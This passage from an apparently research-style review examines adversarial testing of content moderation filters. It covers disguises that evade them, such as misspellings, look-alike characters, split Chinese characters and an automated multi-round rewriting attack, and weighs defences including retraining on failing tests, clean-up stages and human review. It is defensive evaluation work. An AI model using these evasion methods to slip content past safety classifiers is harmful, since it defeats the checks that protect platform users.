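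Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new detector with Perspective on the same texts. But adversarial testing needs scores for altered texts, and the archive can't provide them for test cases written after it was compiled.

OpenAI's service is somewhat better in this respect. Its developer reference page, *Moderations*, lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise the service for offering only a "latest" name, behind which the model can change. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still described the dated version in June 2026, so Alecci and colleagues probably tested the same model a month later. A tester who requests the dated name can repeat a test for as long as OpenAI keeps the model available.

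Testing a live platform is harder still. Twitch repeatedly banned the programs Shukla and colleagues used, even though the programs kept to its message rate limits, and the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts. Some messages, most of them containing particular slurs, also disappeared before AutoMod could check them. The researchers suspect that an earlier stage removed them, but Twitch's documentation doesn't explain where they went. If Twitch changed that stage, anyone repeating the test could get a different result even if AutoMod stayed the same.

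## Does retraining on failing tests make a moderation system more robust?

If a filter lets "Buy cheap umbrellaz here" through, its developers can label that message and other failing tests as violations, add them to the training data, retrain the model and rerun the tests. The papers on MTTM, OASIS and MTAM, which test filters with altered text, pictures and speech respectively, all report large improvements from retraining. Retraining requires access to the model, so their experiments used research models rather than the commercial services.

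### Three retraining experiments

For MTTM, Wang and colleagues trained BERT to detect abuse on 60% of a set of 24,802 tweets. They then took 300 random test cases it had missed, added them to the training data, labelled as toxic, and retrained the model. The 300 cases made up only about 2% of the training data, but the model now missed 3.1% of messages with sound-alikes, down from 62.5%. Its accuracy on the original test messages fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

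The model in the OASIS experiment combines a program that reads the text in a picture with a BERT classifier that judges the text. Wang and colleagues retrained both on 1,000 pictures that had got through. In the results, the average failure rate over all 20 alterations fell from 83.8% to 13.7%. The drop "from 100% to 6%" reported in the paper's introduction is for just one alteration, rotating each letter separately.

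The OASIS figures from before and after retraining may come from different classifiers. The researchers describe retraining a classifier of their own, but all 20 rates from before retraining are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for HateXplain, a public model.

For MTAM, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a voice moderation model from Roblox on equal numbers of insults, sexual clips and harmless clips, all altered in the same ways, without selecting failing tests. The fine-tuned model still missed about 7% of the violations, down from 59%, and it missed 40% of the insults with boosted bass, although the abstract gives the resulting error rate as "nearly 0%".

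| | Misses before retraining | Misses after | Harmless inputs with the same alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTTM | 12.0–81.4% | 0–5.9% | Not tested |
| OASIS | 44–100% | 4–36% | Not tested |
| MTAM | 20–100% | 0–40% | Wrongful flags rose from 1.3% to 4.0% |

The last figure is the only false-positive rate reported in the three experiments. The percentages imply that the retrained voice model wrongly flagged 12 of 300 harmless clips, compared with 4 before retraining. That is a small drawback given how many more violations the model caught, though the counts are too low for a precise estimate.

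The missing check matters most for MTTM, because all 300 added messages were violations. A model could learn from them that odd spelling is a sign of abuse, and its error finding rate (EFR) would still fall. The retrained model flagged 97.8% of the abbreviation tests, which hints at this problem because MTTM's abbreviations may leave nothing offensive in a message. Some of those flags may have been wrong, but all of them count as correct in the EFR.

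### Does the protection extend to new tricks?

In all three experiments, the second round of tests used the same kinds of change as the training data. MTTM also alters the same 20 target words throughout a dataset. A filter retrained on altered umbrella advertisements could learn that "umbrellaz" means "umbrellas" without learning anything general about words that sound alike.

Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*. They altered English comments in nine ways, trained a separate BERT model on each kind of change, and tested every model on all nine. They altered harmless comments as well as toxic ones, so a model couldn't succeed by flagging everything that looked odd. Half the comments were toxic, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The table shows five of the nine models.

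| Change in the training data | Accuracy on the same change | Average accuracy on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 83.9% | 50.2% |
| Swapped letters | 85.8% | 59.0% |
| Look-alike characters | 81.0% | 59.1% |
| Abbreviations | 80.5% | 66.3% |
| Removed letters | 84.9% | 68.1% |

Across the nine models, accuracy averaged 85% on the change each model was trained on and about 62% on the others. Protection carried over between similar changes. A model trained on comments with random harmless words in front was 91.9% accurate on comments that opened with a claim to be an expert. But the model that had learned to handle repeated letters did no better than chance on inserted symbols.

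These results are probably too pessimistic for MTTM, because its retrained model saw many kinds of change at once. A fairer test would retrain on ten of MTTM's relations and measure how often the model misses on the eleventh. None of the three tools' papers reports such a test.

### Why fine-tuning did little in EvoHarmBench

Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on 5,000 posts from a real platform, half of them harmful. They then ran their 12-round rewriting program against each model. The table shows the share of texts that got past each model while still readable.

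| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only the first change is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8 points in a smaller trial. That change came mostly from pornography, where the attack's success rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. The same model got slightly worse on spam and on advertising that directs people elsewhere.

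This doesn't contradict the MTTM result, because the two experiments used different training data and different kinds of test. Jian and colleagues trained on ordinary platform posts, not on rewrites that had fooled the models. Their test also adapts to the model. If fine-tuning teaches a model to recognise one way of disguising a post, the program has 12 rounds to find another, whereas MTTM's retrained model faced a fixed list of changes.

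The models and training methods differ too. Jian and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They also trained the models to answer only "yes" or "no", while the moderation instructions in the test require a reason and a verdict. If the fine-tuned models received those instructions, the mismatch may have hurt their performance.

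Fine-tuning may also have helped in a way the results don't show. Jian and colleagues report how many unaltered texts the large models missed, but not how many the small ones missed. Someone could find out which difference matters most by fine-tuning a model on the successful rewrites and then running 12 new rounds against it.

### Learning to flag too much

The clearest evidence of a drawback comes from a study of Chinese text. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of making OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini better at spotting insults disguised with, for example, split characters, romanised initials or emoji. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column covers ordinary harmless text.

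| Method | Split characters caught | Initials caught | Emoji caught | Harmless text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 59.0 | 50.5 | 73.5 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples | 98.1 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuning on 40 examples | 99.4 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 31.3 |
| 10 examples of each disguise in the prompt | 87.1 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.0 |
| Instructions to restore the text, then judge it | 97.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 3.2 |

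The high detection rates after fine-tuning on ten examples overstate the models' reliability. One fine-tuned model flagged a harmless message admiring somebody for running five kilometres a day. Native speakers also found that, in 43% to 74% of the cases checked, depending on the disguise, fine-tuned models misread the disguises they flagged.

Suppose 27 of every 1,000 posts break the rules, as in the random sample from Bluesky, and all 27 use split characters. At these rates, a system fine-tuned on ten examples would catch about 11 more violations and wrongly flag about 271 more harmless posts.

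MTTM's retraining probably avoided an effect this large because it added the 300 failing tests to thousands of ordinary messages, and the model's overall accuracy held up. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on only a handful of disguised examples, and they acknowledge that larger training sets might do better.

Setting thresholds using adversarial examples can cause the same problem without retraining. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier whose thresholds they tuned on a set of adversarial prompts, 97% of which count as "crime". With those thresholds, the classifier flagged every safe input as crime. Resetting them with a balanced mix of safe and unsafe text fixed this, but the classifier then caught fewer of the adversarial prompts.

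A model that treats unusual spelling as suspicious would also be unfair to some users. Hartmann and colleagues include dialects such as African American English among the harmless text that moderation services can mistake for hate speech. To detect this fault, a tester needs harmless messages altered in the same ways as the violations. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) provides such a dataset, with a neutral and a toxic version of each text and a disguised copy of each version.

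### Cleaning up the text first

A clean-up stage before the classifier, like the one in Baidu's patent, needs no retraining. Górski and colleagues added one that reduced by two-thirds the number of verdicts that changed when the text was disguised. It also raised the classifier's average F1 score on disguised text by 6.9 percentage points.

Clean-up works best when it restores the original text exactly, as it can with look-alike letters from another alphabet or invisible spaces. It can also destroy information. In the Chinese examples, deleting every emoji would sometimes delete the insult. Abusaqer et al. (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, keep emoticons, punctuation patterns and some capital letters because these may help to identify hate speech, though they don't report measuring the benefit.

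Clean-up can also work against retraining. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, found that cleaning a sample of 1,892 training texts turned 35.4% of them into exact duplicates of others, which left the model no altered examples to learn from. The study tested eight combinations of training and testing. In two of them, models trained on cleaned text received text that had not been cleaned in the same way, and they lost 12.8 and 15.8 percentage points under attack. The other six combinations lost less than 3.4 points. A developer who relies on clean-up should therefore keep some altered text in the training data, in case the clean-up misses some alterations.

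Yang and colleagues tested a more flexible kind of clean-up, instructing the model to look for signs of a disguise, work out the original wording and judge that. Detection rates were nearly the same as with fine-tuning, and there were about a tenth as many wrongful flags. The model still misread 48% of the split characters it was checked on, and the researchers didn't measure how often it wrongly flagged disguised harmless text.

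### Repeated rounds and second reviews

Users keep inventing new tricks, so one round of retraining is unlikely to be enough. Vidgen and colleagues used four rounds of human-written tests, which have an advantage over MTTM's 300 cases because many were small rewrites of other messages that reversed the correct label. A detector trained on such pairs has to learn what makes a message hateful, since unusual wording appears in both hateful and non-hateful messages.

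However, each new round of retraining can erase what the model learned in earlier ones. When Kang and colleagues trained one model on their nine kinds of change in sequence, its final accuracy averaged 65.6% and had fallen to 54.3% on the first kind. Training on all nine together gave 86.4%. Replaying some old examples during later training gave 83.3%, so developers should keep their old failing tests.

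A second review can catch some of the first filter's mistakes. Nandwana and colleagues describe moderation models for chatbots as one layer among several. But adding another automatic filter helps less if the same disguise gets past both, as many of the rewrites by Jian and colleagues did.

Human reviewers can correct wrongful flags, but this takes time. In the example with 1,000 posts, they would have to read about 42 posts flagged by the original GPT-4o-mini, or about 324 flagged by the version fine-tuned on ten examples. Reviewers who see only flagged posts also can't catch violations that the filter missed. Sending them near-threshold posts as well may not be enough, because a well-disguised violation can score far below the threshold.
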